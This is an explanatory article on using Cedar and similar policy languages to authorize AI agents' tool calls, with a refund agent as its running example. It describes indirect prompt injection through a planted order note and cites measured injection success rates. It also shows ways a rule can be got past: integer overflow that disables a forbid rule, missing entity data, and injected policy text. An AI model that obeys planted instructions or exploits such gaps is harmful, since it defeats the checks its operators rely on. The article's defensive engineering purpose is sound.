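# Authorization policy languages for AI agents' tool calls and what can be proved about them

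## How a tool call becomes an authorization request

An authorization policy language is a formal language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. A program called a policy engine checks each request against those rules and returns allow or deny. Organizations have long used these languages to control which users can open which files or change which records, and they now also use them to control AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and issuing calls to software tools to carry out a task. One call may look up an order and the next may pay out money. A policy engine in front of the tools can stop a call before it has any effect.

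Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), omits many features of ordinary programming languages so that software can prove statements about every request a set of rules would allow. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, can express more, so proofs about Rego rules are harder to get. How much we can conclude from any such proof about an agent's safety depends partly on which facts about a tool call reach the policy engine.

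### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, checks that text for a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The orchestrator runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces more text, and the cycle repeats until its output contains no tool call.

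AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses the example of an online retailer's customer-service agent. The agent's tools include ProcessRefund, which refunds a customer, and ApplyBulkDiscount, which lowers the price of a large order.

The agent has to learn somehow that these tools exist. Many agents do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, as Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recounts. A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the agent's side is the client. The client sends a `tools/list` message, and the server returns a definition of each tool. For the refund tool it might look like this:

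```json
{
  "name": "ProcessRefund",
  "description": "Refund a customer for an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "orderId":      { "type": "string" },
      "refundAmount": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["orderId", "refundAmount"]
  }
}
```

The client passes this text to the model, which uses the description to decide when to call the tool and the input schema to fill in the arguments. When the model selects the tool, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the arguments.

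The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It tells servers to validate inputs and implement access controls, and it recommends that a human be able to deny calls, but it leaves open how to do this. Microsoft complained in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before the call runs. The input schema can't replace that check, because although it can require `refundAmount` to be an integer and even state a maximum, it cannot set one limit for ordinary customers and another for the retailer's best ones.

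### Why the model's instructions are a weak place for limits

The easiest way to cap refunds is to write "never refund $500 or more" in the model's instructions. This works much of the time, but the model also receives customers' messages, order notes and tool outputs in the same stream of text as its instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text into that stream which the model then follows as an instruction. The attack is indirect when the attacker never talks to the agent but plants the text where the agent will read it, such as in an order note claiming that a manager has approved a $4,000 refund.

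*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent the older attack because a database engine can keep commands and values separate. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so training and filters can make a successful injection less likely but probably cannot rule it out. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The article recommends using deterministic safeguards, which do not rely on a language model, to limit what the system can do.

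Measured success rates vary with the model and the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and met a test of concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker often cannot. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of the same kind of attack, found higher rates. On average, a language model judge rated 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a heuristic check rated 15.4%. GPT-5, one of the models tested, often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate prerequisite of its task. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so users would often have had little reason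 to suspect an attack.

Even the 0.5% is uncomfortable for a retailer, since an attacker who fails can try again with different wording.

In a more direct test of written instructions, Microsoft put safety rules only in the prompt, and 26.67% of adversarial scenarios ended in a policy violation. The test was small and internal, with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, and Microsoft was introducing its own alternative at the time, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

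An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is asked to summarize issues from one engineering project but has a credential that can read many projects. The credential permits reads from all of them, though only some of those reads are part of the task. Millstone and colleagues object to using prompts as the guard because the same reasoner must then both interpret untrusted data and enforce its own limits. An injection that succeeds against the reasoner may therefore disable the guard as well.

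The retailer could limit the agent in other ways. It could fix the agent's steps in advance, but that removes most of the reason for using an agent. It could have a person approve every refund, but that is slow and, as AWS notes, leads people to approve things out of fatigue. It could also put the check inside the code of ProcessRefund, which seems fine for one tool and one cap. With many tools, though, an auditor would have to read all of their code to find out what the agent may do.

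### The gateway and the policy engine

AWS recommends putting a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway intercepts each tool call, asks the policy engine whether to allow it, and passes the call on only if the engine allows it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for the messages between the two components, calls the gateway the policy enforcement point and the engine the policy decision point. The distinction matters because even a faultless engine has no effect on calls that bypass the gateway.

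Besides blocking calls, the AWS gateway omits tools that the policies would always deny from its `tools/list` response, so the model never sees them. Millstone and colleagues warn that a hidden tool still needs a check on each call if it remains callable. Their own system can permit a call, deny it, or hold it until someone outside the agent decides.

The design combines two old ideas. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run every time, and to be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The second idea is to write access rules separately from application code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) defend this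 practice in *Cedar*, arguing that rules buried in code are hard to get right, audit and change. AWS now offers a Cedar engine with its agent gateway, Microsoft has released an open-source toolkit that accepts Cedar or Rego rules, and Millstone's company, Redpanda, runs its own boundary in production.

### One refund, from the model's output to the decision

Suppose a customer has signed in to the retailer's site and complains that a $450 coffee machine arrived broken. The model decides on a refund, and the client sends this message to the gateway:

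```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "ProcessRefund",
    "arguments": { "orderId": "A-1182", "refundAmount": 450 }
  }
}
```

Along with it comes a token, a short digitally signed record that identifies the customer and lists some facts about them, such as their customer tier. The gateway now has to turn the message and the token into something the engine can evaluate. Cedar's documentation frames every authorization request as one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context holds the remaining circumstances. AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out how its gateway fills in these parts. For the coffee machine the result is:

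```
principal:  AgentCore::OAuthUser::"customer-8841"
action:     AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund"
resource:   AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway"
context:    { "input": { "orderId": "A-1182", "refundAmount": 450 } }
```

The principal comes from the token, the action from the tool's name and the context from the arguments. A real deployment would have longer names for the action and the gateway. The principal in this request is the customer the agent acts for, and the model does not appear in the request. A company could instead give the agent its own identity and write rules about that identity, as Redpanda does.

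In AWS's service, the resource is always the gateway rather than the order. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, policy authors cannot add new types of object, so the engine's only information about order A-1182 is what the model put in the call. Cedar itself does not have this restriction. In the to-do-list application that Cutler and colleagues use as their example, the resource is the list that a user wants to open. The application supplies the engine with data, called the entity store, on who owns the list and which groups can read it.

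The policy that caps refunds takes four lines of Cedar:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"retail-gateway")
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The first three lines are the scope, which limits the rule to requests from signed-in users to call the refund tool through this gateway. The last line is a condition on the arguments. The engine checks each part against the request. The principal has the right type, the action and gateway match, and 450 is less than 500, so the rule permits the call. If no other rule forbids it, the engine returns "allow" and the gateway forwards the call to the refund service, which refunds the customer.

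Suppose the planted order note causes the model to request $4,000. The authorization request is the same as before except for the amount. The condition fails, so no rule permits the call, and Cedar denies it by default. The engine receives only the four parts of the request, not the order note. The attacker can influence the arguments through the note, but no wording will make this rule permit $4,000.

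A refund of exactly $500 fails the test in the last line because the comparison is strict. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as $500 or less but mistakenly implements it with `<`. The type of the number also matters, because Cedar's documentation reserves the plain comparison operators for Long, its whole-number type. AWS's gateway translates the tool's input schema into a Cedar schema, which declares the types of entities, actions and arguments that policies may mention. A JSON `integer` becomes a Long, while a JSON `number` becomes a Decimal, so the retailer should declare refund amounts as integers, in whole dollars or in cents.

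### Roles and attributes

Policy authors usually distinguish two styles of rule. Role-based access control grants permissions to a role and assigns people to it. For example, members of the refund supervisors' team may call ProcessRefund. Attribute-based access control tests attributes, which are named facts about the principal, the resource or the context. The cap on refunds is attribute-based because it tests a fact in the context.

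AWS gives a more detailed attribute-based rule for the retailer's other tool, ApplyBulkDiscount. The rule permits a call when the customer's tier is Platinum and the order is for at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The tier comes from the signed token, so the model cannot alter it. The quantity and product types come from the model's call, and the rule limits which values are accepted but does not check that they are true.

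The two styles overlap in practice. AWS's gateway takes a user's role from the token and attaches it to the principal as a tag, so a rule about roles there tests an attribute. Cedar's guide to design patterns similarly notes that ownership can be treated as a role or as a relationship between a user and a document. Cedar can express rules based on roles, attributes or relationships.

### Three claims behind one assurance

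The retailer's security team might want to assure its managers that the agent cannot do serious damage with refunds. That assurance includes at least three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the engine returns the answer the language's definition prescribes for every request and every set of rules. This claim doesn't depend on what the rules are about, so it covers a hospital's policies as well as a retailer's refund policies. If it is false, the text of the rules is not a reliable guide to what the gateway will do.

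Another claim is about the rules the retailer wrote. The four-line policy permits no refund of $500 or more, but the engine evaluates it together with the retailer's other policies, and one of those may permit supervisors to issue refunds of any amount. The team wants to know whether the full set would permit any request for a refund of $500 or more, whatever its principal and arguments. Testing a few hundred requests can't rule that out. Policy analysis reasons about every possible request at once, so it can settle the question for languages that are simple enough.

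The managers care about the claim about damage. Even if the engine is correct and the cap holds for every request, the agent can still refund $450 for a coffee machine that arrived in perfect condition, or refund the same order on both Monday and Tuesday, without breaking the rule.

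## How Cedar decides a request and what is proved about its engine

Checking that an engine gives the right answers requires a definition of those answers, and Cedar's is short enough to apply by hand.

### From rules to a decision

Each Cedar policy starts with its effect, `permit` or `forbid`, followed by a scope and any conditions, like those of the $500 refund cap. According to Cedar's documentation, the scope is required, while conditions are optional and go in `when` and `unless` clauses.

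Cutler and colleagues define a policy's meaning by converting it into one true-or-false expression. They use "and" to join the scope constraints, each `when` condition, and the negation of each `unless` condition. A request satisfies the policy if the expression evaluates to true.

Some expressions need facts that aren't in the request, such as who bought an order. The engine looks these up in the entity store, which maps each entity's name to a record of its attributes and a set of its ancestors. An entity's ancestors are the groups that contain it, the groups that contain those groups, and so on. No entity may be its own ancestor, so the links form a directed acyclic graph. The test `a in b` is true if `a` and `b` are the same entity or `b` is an ancestor of `a`.

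The engine then allows the request if at least one `permit` policy evaluates to true and no `forbid` policy evaluates to true. Otherwise it denies the request.

In AWS's agent gateway the resource is always the gateway itself, so suppose that the retailer runs Cedar in a gateway of its own. It can then make the order the resource and describe its orders and staff in the entity store. It writes three policies:

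```
// Customer rule: refunds under $500 on your own orders
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { resource.buyer == principal && context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

// Supervisor rule: supervisors may refund any order
permit (principal in Team::"supervisors",
        action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource);

// Final-sale rule: nobody may refund a final sale
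forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { resource.finalSale };
```

The same customer bought orders A-1182 and A-1190, and only A-1190 was a final sale. An employee called Dana, who also works through the agent, belongs to the team `west-supervisors`, which belongs to the team `supervisors`. Three requests come out as follows:

| Request | Customer rule | Supervisor rule | Final-sale rule | Decision |
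|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, order A-1182, $450 | true | false | false | allow |
| Dana, order A-1182, $4,000 | false | true | false | allow |
| Dana, order A-1190, $4,000 | false | true | true | deny |

The customer rule is true for the customer's request because the store lists the customer as the buyer and 450 is less than 500. For Dana's requests, the rule is false because Dana isn't the buyer. The engine doesn't check the amount, since `&&` skips its right-hand side when its left-hand side is false. The supervisor rule is true for Dana because `supervisors` is among her ancestors, even though she belongs to it only through another team. On order A-1190, the final-sale rule is also true, so the request is denied, and adding more `permit` policies would not change that.

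The engine returns each decision with the names of the policies that determined it and of any policies that produced an error. The retailer will want to log both sets of names.

### What the language leaves out

A Cedar policy can't run a general loop, change a stored value, read a file or contact another computer. It can't read the clock either, so a rule about office hours works only if the gateway puts the time in the context. The decision therefore depends only on the policy set, the request and the entity store.

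Evaluating one policy can't affect another, so the engine can evaluate them in any order. Evaluation always ends. Most operators take constant time, and those that go through a set take time proportional to its size, so a short policy can't block the gateway for an hour, though a very long one might. According to Cedar's security documentation, the language doesn't limit the size of policies or requests, so services that accept them from outsiders should set a limit.

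The rigid form of the scope also helps speed up authorization. A service with thousands of policies can index them by the principal and resource named in each scope, using "any" where a scope names none. For Dana's refund of A-1182, the relevant principals are Dana, her two teams and "any", and the relevant resources are the order and "any". That makes eight pairs to look up, however many policies the retailer has. Cutler and colleagues call the policies retrieved this way a slice. In their tests, slicing made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average when they generated the policies from templates.

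In exchange for all this, the retailer accepts a less expressive language. Cedar can't add up the prices in a list of items, so the gateway would have to compute the total and put it in the context. The engine also keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can't take Monday's refund into account when it evaluates Tuesday's unless the retailer records Monday's refund in the attributes of the order.

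### The validator

If a policy author types `finalSail` for `finalSale`, the policy still follows Cedar's grammar, and the mistake surfaces only when the engine evaluates it. Cedar's validator is a separate program that finds such mistakes earlier by comparing policies with a schema. The retailer's schema might look like this:

```
entity Team in [Team];
entity User in [Team];
entity Order { buyer: User, finalSale: Bool, refunded?: Long };
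entity Cart  { owner: User };

action ProcessRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [User], resource: [Order],
  context: { input: { refundAmount: Long } }
};
action ApplyBulkDiscount appliesTo {
  principal: [User], resource: [Cart],
  context: { input: { quantity: Long } }
};
```

The question mark makes `refunded` optional. Only an order with an earlier refund has this attribute, which holds the amount already paid back.

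The validator checks each policy against one action at a time. For every combination of principal type and resource type that the schema lists for the action, it substitutes the action into the policy and checks that the types of all the parts fit together. A policy passes only if it passes for every combination.

Checking this way avoids many false alarms. Take a policy that lets users do anything with their own orders:

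```
permit (principal, action, resource)
when { resource is Order && resource.buyer == principal };
```

For ApplyBulkDiscount the resource is a cart, and carts have no `buyer`, so a simpler checker would reject the policy. Cedar's validator gives the type False to expressions that are certain to be false and the type True to expressions that are certain to be true. Under ApplyBulkDiscount, `resource is Order` has type False, so the validator skips the right-hand side, which the engine would never evaluate. Under ProcessRefund the same test has type True, so the validator checks `resource.buyer`. Orders have a `buyer`, so the policy passes. If a policy has type False under every action, the validator warns that it can never apply. This warning is useful for a `forbid`, because one that never applies blocks nothing.

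A policy must test that an optional attribute is present before using it. The validator rejects `resource.refunded > 0` because some orders lack the attribute, but it accepts `resource has refunded && resource.refunded > 0`. From the `has` test, the validator records that the attribute is present wherever the test succeeds, which Cutler and colleagues call a capability. It then uses that capability to check the right-hand side of `&&`.

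The validator also rejects some harmless policies. Cedar's guide to operators gives the example `(3 == 4) && 3`. The engine evaluates this to false, but the validator doesn't compare the values of literals, so it rejects the expression because the right side is a number. Policy authors who find this too strict can skip validation, because the engine also runs unvalidated policies. Skipping it is convenient for a prototype but unwise for a gateway that pays out money.

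### The theorems

Cedar's developers wrote a second version of the engine and the validator in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs about their programs. Lean checks every step of a proof. The Lean version, which the developers call the model, serves as Cedar's official specification. As Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, report, they proved seven properties of it:

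- Forbid overrides permit: if a request satisfies any `forbid` policy, the engine denies it, however many `permit` policies it also satisfies.
- Default deny: if a request satisfies no `permit` policy, the engine denies it.
- Explicit allow: if the engine allows a request, the request satisfied at least one `permit` policy.
- Order independence: shuffling or duplicating the policies never changes the decision.
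- Sound slicing: the slice for a request gives the same decision as the full policy set.
- Validation soundness: if the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never produces a type error, such as a comparison between text and a number.
- Termination: every function in the model finishes.

Some of these results are less impressive than they sound. Default deny is the contrapositive of explicit allow, since every decision is either allow or deny. The proof that forbid overrides permit takes only a few steps because the property is nearly explicit in the definition of the decision, which is reassuring.

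They are still useful. Lean rechecks the theorems whenever the developers change the model, and an auditor can rely on them without reading it.

Validation soundness was the hardest property to prove. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that its proof took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, compared with 347 lines for all the proofs about evaluation and authorization. According to Cedar's current Lean documentation, the theorem applies when the schema is well formed, the validator accepts the policies, and the request and entity data match the schema. Each policy then evaluates to true or false, or stops with one of three errors: a missing entity, a bad value of an extension type such as a decimal, or arithmetic out of range.

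### When a rule hits an error

Those three errors matter because the engine skips any policy that stops with an error. The decision depends on which policies evaluate to true, and a failed policy hasn't, so the engine decides as if it did not exist. Skipping a `permit` is safe, since at worst the engine wrongly denies a request, but skipping a `forbid` can let a harmful request through.

Suppose the retailer adds a rule that a repeat refund must not take an order's total above $5,000:

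```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { resource has refunded &&
       resource.refunded + context.input.refundAmount > 5000 };
```

Order A-1182 has already had $450 refunded. If Dana's agent requests another $4,600, the sum is 5,050, so the rule is true and the engine denies the request. If the agent instead requests $9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number that Cedar's Long type can hold, adding 450 overflows. Many languages would wrap around to a negative number, but Cedar raises an error and the engine skips the rule. The supervisor rule is still true and the final-sale rule is false, so the engine allows the refund.

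The policy passes validation because the validator checks that both numbers are Longs, but not how large they might be. The theorem that forbid overrides permit still holds, since it applies only to a `forbid` that evaluates to true.

A refund service would presumably refuse to pay nine quintillion dollars, but then the protection comes from the refund service. And the amount is an argument that the model fills in, so an attacker who can steer the model can try extreme values. The retailer can remove the problem by moving the addition to the other side:

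```
context.input.refundAmount > 5000 - resource.refunded
```

The subtraction now uses only the retailer's own figures. It gives 4,550, and the engine denies anything larger.

A missing entity is a more likely accident. Say Dana's agent requests a refund on the final-sale order A-1190, but the gateway's database times out and the gateway sends the request without the order's record. Reading `resource.finalSale` then causes an error, the engine skips the final-sale rule, and the supervisor rule allows the refund. Rewriting the condition closes this gap:

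```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
unless { resource has finalSale && resource.finalSale == false };
```

If there is no record, the `has` test is false, so the `unless` condition fails and the rule forbids the refund. The cloud blog One Cloud Please recommends this pattern and suggests that developers consider having the application override an "allow" whenever the engine reports an error. The override seems a sensible default for an agent that moves money.

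Cedar deliberately skips policies that fail with an error. The source code of its Rust library, version 4.11.0, has a single error mode called Skip, with a comment that the developers debated others. One of the library's tests combines a rule that permits everything with a `forbid` that reads an absent attribute, and the expected answer is "allow". If Cedar instead denied a request whenever any policy failed, one faulty rule could lock everybody out.

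Cedar's guide to validation sets out which errors the validator rules out:

| Mistake | Does validation exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Misspelled entity type, action or attribute | Yes |
| Operator applied to the wrong type, such as `"14" > 3` | Yes |
| Optional attribute read without a `has` test | Yes |
| Malformed IP address or decimal | Yes, in the default strict mode, which accepts only literal text |
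| Integer overflow | No |
| Entity absent from the store | No |
| Request or entity data that doesn't match the schema | No, the application has to check this |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the retailer's database stores `finalSale` as the text "yes", the validated final-sale rule fails on every order and never blocks anything. Cedar has functions that check requests and entity data against the schema, but the engine doesn't run them by default. Changing the schema can have the same effect on policies validated against the old one.

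### From the Lean model to the Rust engine

The theorems are about the Lean model, but the gateway runs a different program, written in Rust. To avoid this gap, Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying the Lean code itself, which Lean can translate into C. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and the generated C would be hard to debug. They also considered proving theorems directly about the Rust code, but in 2024 the tools for this couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. Instead, they wrote the Rust engine separately and tested it against the model, a process they call verification-guided development.

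The main technique is differential random testing. A generator produces a random policy, entity store and request, and the test harness runs both programs on them. If the answers differ, at least one program has a bug. Purely random inputs would be useless, since nearly every policy would mention attributes that don't exist, so one generator first creates a schema and then builds data and policies to match it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced were just `true` or `false`. The team added another generator that cut this to 9.7%. Each test target runs for six hours a day, long enough for most targets to test millions of inputs.

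Proof and testing caught different bugs. Attempts at the proofs exposed four in the validator. One was an infinite loop, which came to light because Lean demands a proof that each function terminates, and which random testing had missed. Testing found 21 bugs:

- Ten were disagreements between the Rust code and the model. In one, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IP addresses. In another the model was at fault, because it rejected a valid IPv6 address.
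- Eight were in the parser and the formatter, which have no Lean model. The team tested these by printing a policy, reading it back and checking that nothing had changed.
- Three were violations of validation soundness, all of which the team found before finishing the proof.

In one disagreement, the two programs measured string length differently, and the developers dropped the feature from the language because they decided it would confuse users.

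Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed, all since fixed. In the most worrying one, the Rust engine incorrectly implemented `in`, the operator that decides whether Dana counts as a supervisor, and the generators never produced an input that exposed the bug. Millions of test runs a day without a disagreement make a common disagreement very unlikely, but they give much less assurance about rare inputs, which an attacker may look for.

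### What remains trusted

Anyone who relies on Cedar's theorems also relies on several things outside them, including Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. There is good evidence that the kernel is right to accept Cedar's proofs. Lean's *Test "cedar"* runs a collection of proof checkers on the exported proofs, and the official checker and most of the others accept them. Lean's reference manual also describes a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem, which lets readers detect an unfinished proof.

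The Rust compiler is also trusted, as are the parser and the tests that connect the model to the engine. Cedar's developers use only the safe subset of Rust, which prevents memory errors but doesn't guarantee correct logic.

The largest trusted part is probably the application around the engine. It has to establish who the user is, supply accurate entity data and keep attackers from editing the policies. Cedar's security documentation gives the example of an application that builds a policy by pasting a user's input into the scope. An attacker can supply text that completes the scope and comments out the rest of the line. The resulting policy is valid and permits everyone to do everything, so even a correct engine would enforce it.

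### The model and the project in 2026

The developers first modelled Cedar in another verification language, Dafny. Cedar (2023) proposed moving to Lean in October of that year, and the developers deprecated the Dafny version in a release of March 2024. AWS says no new version of Cedar comes out until the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) reports that updating the model and proofs took 26 person-days for a new date and time type and one person-day for tags on entities.

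Newer theorems cover decisions made with less information. One applies to policies that follow only a limited number of links from the request into the entity store. It guarantees that the application can load only the data within that distance and get the same answer. Another, in Cedar's Lean documentation, applies to requests with some parts still unknown. If the engine can already reach a decision, filling in the unknown parts won't change it. A gateway could use a guarantee like this to hide a tool before the model has chosen any arguments.

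Cedar belonged to AWS alone until October 8, 2025, when the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted it at Sandbox, its entry level. Torlak's version of the Lean model covers every feature of Cedar 4.4 and includes a verified translation of policies into logical formulas, so one can prove properties of the retailer's own rules.

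## How Cedar policies are translated into formulas a solver can check

To find out whether its refund policies ever permit a refund of $500 or more, the retailer's team has to consider all 2^64 values of a Cedar Long, along with every possible customer, order and entity store. Cedar's analysis tools cover all these cases by translating the policies into a logical formula and giving it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

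### What an SMT solver does

The simplest formulas join true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". A satisfiability solver searches for truth values that make the whole formula true. For "(p or q) and not p" it finds that p must be false and q true. No truth values make "p and not p" true, so the solver reports it as unsatisfiable.

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. In an SMT formula the letters can be statements about numbers, strings, sets or other objects, and a theory is the set of rules for one kind of object. Here is a small formula about a refund:

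```
(amount < 500 or supervisor) and amount >= 500
```

One part of the solver assigns truth values to the statements without using their meaning. Suppose it first makes `amount < 500` and `amount >= 500` both true. Another part, which implements arithmetic, rejects that combination, and the solver doesn't try it again. The first part then makes `supervisor` true and `amount < 500` false, which is consistent. The solver returns "satisfiable" and a solution, such as an amount of 500 requested by a supervisor.

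To prove that a claim holds for every request, the tools have the solver search for a request that breaks it. If no values satisfy "the policies allow this request and the amount is at least 500", the policies allow only amounts below 500. Any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample that the team can inspect.

A solver can reliably check only some kinds of formula. A class of formulas is decidable if some program finishes with the right answer for every formula in the class. Outside such classes, a solver may time out or answer "unknown", which proves nothing. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that its policies translate into a decidable part of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers.

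### Types, requests and the entity store

According to Cedar's Lean documentation, the symbolic compiler, which does the translation, needs policies in the form that the type checker produces. A retailer whose policies fail type checking therefore can't analyze them. Like the validator, the compiler handles one combination of principal type, action and resource type at a time. The retailer's schema gives two combinations, a user refunding an order and a user discounting a cart.

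Each Cedar type has a counterpart in the solver:

| Cedar type | Solver type |
|---|---|
| Bool | Boolean |
| Long | Vector of 64 bits |
| String | String |
| Set | Finite set |
| Entity type, such as `Order` | Datatype with one field, the entity's ID |
| Record | Datatype with one field for each attribute |
| Optional attribute | Option: either `none` or `some` value |

Bit vectors are harder to read than mathematical integers, but mathematical integers never overflow, so a solver using them would miss requests that cause an overflow in the engine. Finite sets are an extension of one solver, cvc5, and aren't part of the SMT-LIB standard. According to Cedar's documentation of the solver interface, the Lean tools support only cvc5.

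The compiler represents the request as constants. In SMT, a constant is a single value that the solver can choose. For a refund, the action is already known, while the principal is some user, the resource is some order and the refund amount is some 64-bit number.

The entity store is harder to represent, because the solver has to consider every store that the schema allows. The compiler represents the store with functions. One takes an order and returns its attributes, another takes a user and returns the teams above that user, and a third does the same for teams. These functions are uninterpreted, which means that the formula doesn't fix what they return. The only rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs, according to Aalto University's course notes. The solver can make anybody the buyer of order A-1182, but the order has only one buyer within each solution.

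Slightly simplified, the declarations for a refund are:

```
(declare-datatype Option (par (T) ((none) (some (val T)))))
(declare-datatype User  ((User  (userId  String))))
(declare-datatype Team  ((Team  (teamId  String))))
(declare-datatype Order ((Order (orderId String))))
(declare-datatype OrderAttrs ((OrderAttrs
  (buyer User) (finalSale Bool)
  (refunded (Option (_ BitVec 64))))))

(declare-const principal    User)
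(declare-const resource     Order)
(declare-const refundAmount (_ BitVec 64))

(declare-fun orderAttrs (Order) OrderAttrs)
(declare-fun userTeams  (User)  (Set Team))
(declare-fun teamTeams  (Team)  (Set Team))
```

### Translating the refund policies by hand

The retailer's customer rule has the condition `resource.buyer == principal && context.input.refundAmount < 500`. The compiler works from the inside out. `resource` becomes the constant of the same name, and `resource.buyer` becomes the `buyer` field of whatever `orderAttrs` returns for it. Cedar's `==` becomes `=`, and `<` becomes `bvslt`, the "less than" operator for bit vectors that can be negative. The result is:

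```
(and (= (buyer (orderAttrs resource)) principal)
     (bvslt refundAmount (_ bv500 64)))
```

To check this rule alone against the cap, the team adds the opposite of what it hopes to prove:

```
(bvsge refundAmount (_ bv500 64))
```

No number is both below 500 and at least 500, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the cap holds for every customer, order and entity store, but only for this rule.

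The other two rules are shorter. The supervisor rule requires the supervisors' team to be among the teams above the principal, and the final-sale rule reads one field of the order:

```
(set.member (Team "supervisors") (userTeams principal))
(finalSale (orderAttrs resource))
```

The three policies together allow a refund if the customer or supervisor formula is true and the final-sale formula is false. With the condition that the amount is at least 500, the solver now finds a solution, such as a supervisor, an order that isn't a final sale, and an amount of 500. The retailer presumably wants supervisors to have this power, so the team can add the condition that the principal isn't a supervisor, which makes the formula unsatisfiable again.

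The team could also check that no permitted refund is negative. This check would fail because a Long can be negative and the customer rule sets no lower limit. The solver could return a counterexample in which a customer requests a refund of minus one dollar on their own order. Testing by hand could miss this case, since people tend to try values near the limit, such as 499, 500 and 501.

### Errors

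These formulas leave out errors. A Cedar expression can produce an error instead of a value, so the compiler gives every expression an option type. The result is `some` value if evaluation succeeds and `none` if it fails. A policy applies only if its result is `some true`, which matches the engine, since it skips policies that fail to evaluate.

The retailer's rule against repeat refunds shows why this matters. It forbids a refund if `resource.refunded + context.input.refundAmount > 5000`. In outline, its translation is:

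```
if the order has no earlier refund:  some false
else if the addition overflows:      none
else:                                some (sum > 5000)
```

For an order with $450 already refunded, the solver can search for a permitted refund that brings the total above $5,000. It finds one among the 450 largest values of a Long, which cause an overflow that makes the result `none` and disables the rule. Random tests would almost never pick one of these 450 values out of 2^64, but the solver can derive one from the formula.

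The compiler uses `none` for every kind of error, so the translation can't distinguish one error from another, according to Cedar's documentation of the correctness proof. This doesn't affect decisions, because the engine skips a failed policy whatever the cause.

### Teams inside teams

With uninterpreted functions alone, the solver can consider group hierarchies that can't occur in a real entity store. A real hierarchy is acyclic, so no team is above itself, and transitive, so the teams above Dana include any that are above her own team. The declarations so far don't enforce these properties on `userTeams` and `teamTeams`.

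Cutler and colleagues give an expression that exposes the problem:

```
Team::"A" in Team::"B" && Team::"B" in Team::"A"
```

This expression can never be true, since A and B would each be above the other. But the solver can let `teamTeams` return {B} for A and {A} for B, and report a solution. A developer trying to prove that the expression is always false would get a false alarm, with a counterexample that no valid store could contain.

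The obvious remedy is to add the two properties to the formula. Writing above(t) for the set of teams above team t, they are:

```
acyclic:     for all t,       t is not in above(t)
transitive:  for all t1, t2,  if t2 is in above(t1),
                              then above(t2) is a subset of above(t1)
```

The phrase "for all" is a quantifier, and here it ranges over infinitely many possible teams, since any string can be a team's ID. To use a quantified statement, a solver must substitute particular teams into it. It may choose unhelpful ones, and it may be unable to determine when it has tried enough. These statements make the encoding undecidable, so the solver may time out or return "unknown".

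Cedar avoids the quantifiers by using a limit built into the language. Because a policy has no general loops, it can look at only a limited number of entities, which the compiler can list from the policy's text. Cutler and colleagues call this list the footprint. According to Cedar's documentation of the procedure, it contains the parts of the policy that can directly produce an entity:

- variables such as `principal`
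- entities that the policy names, such as `Team::"supervisors"`
- attributes and tags that hold an entity, such as `resource.buyer`

The list may harmlessly include entities that a particular evaluation never reaches. The compiler then states the two properties only for the footprint.

In the example, the footprint is A and B. The contradiction now takes a few steps:

1. The first half of the expression puts B in above(A).
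2. The second half puts A in above(B).
3. By transitivity for this pair, everything in above(B) is also in above(A).
4. So A is in above(A), which the acyclicity constraint for A rules out.

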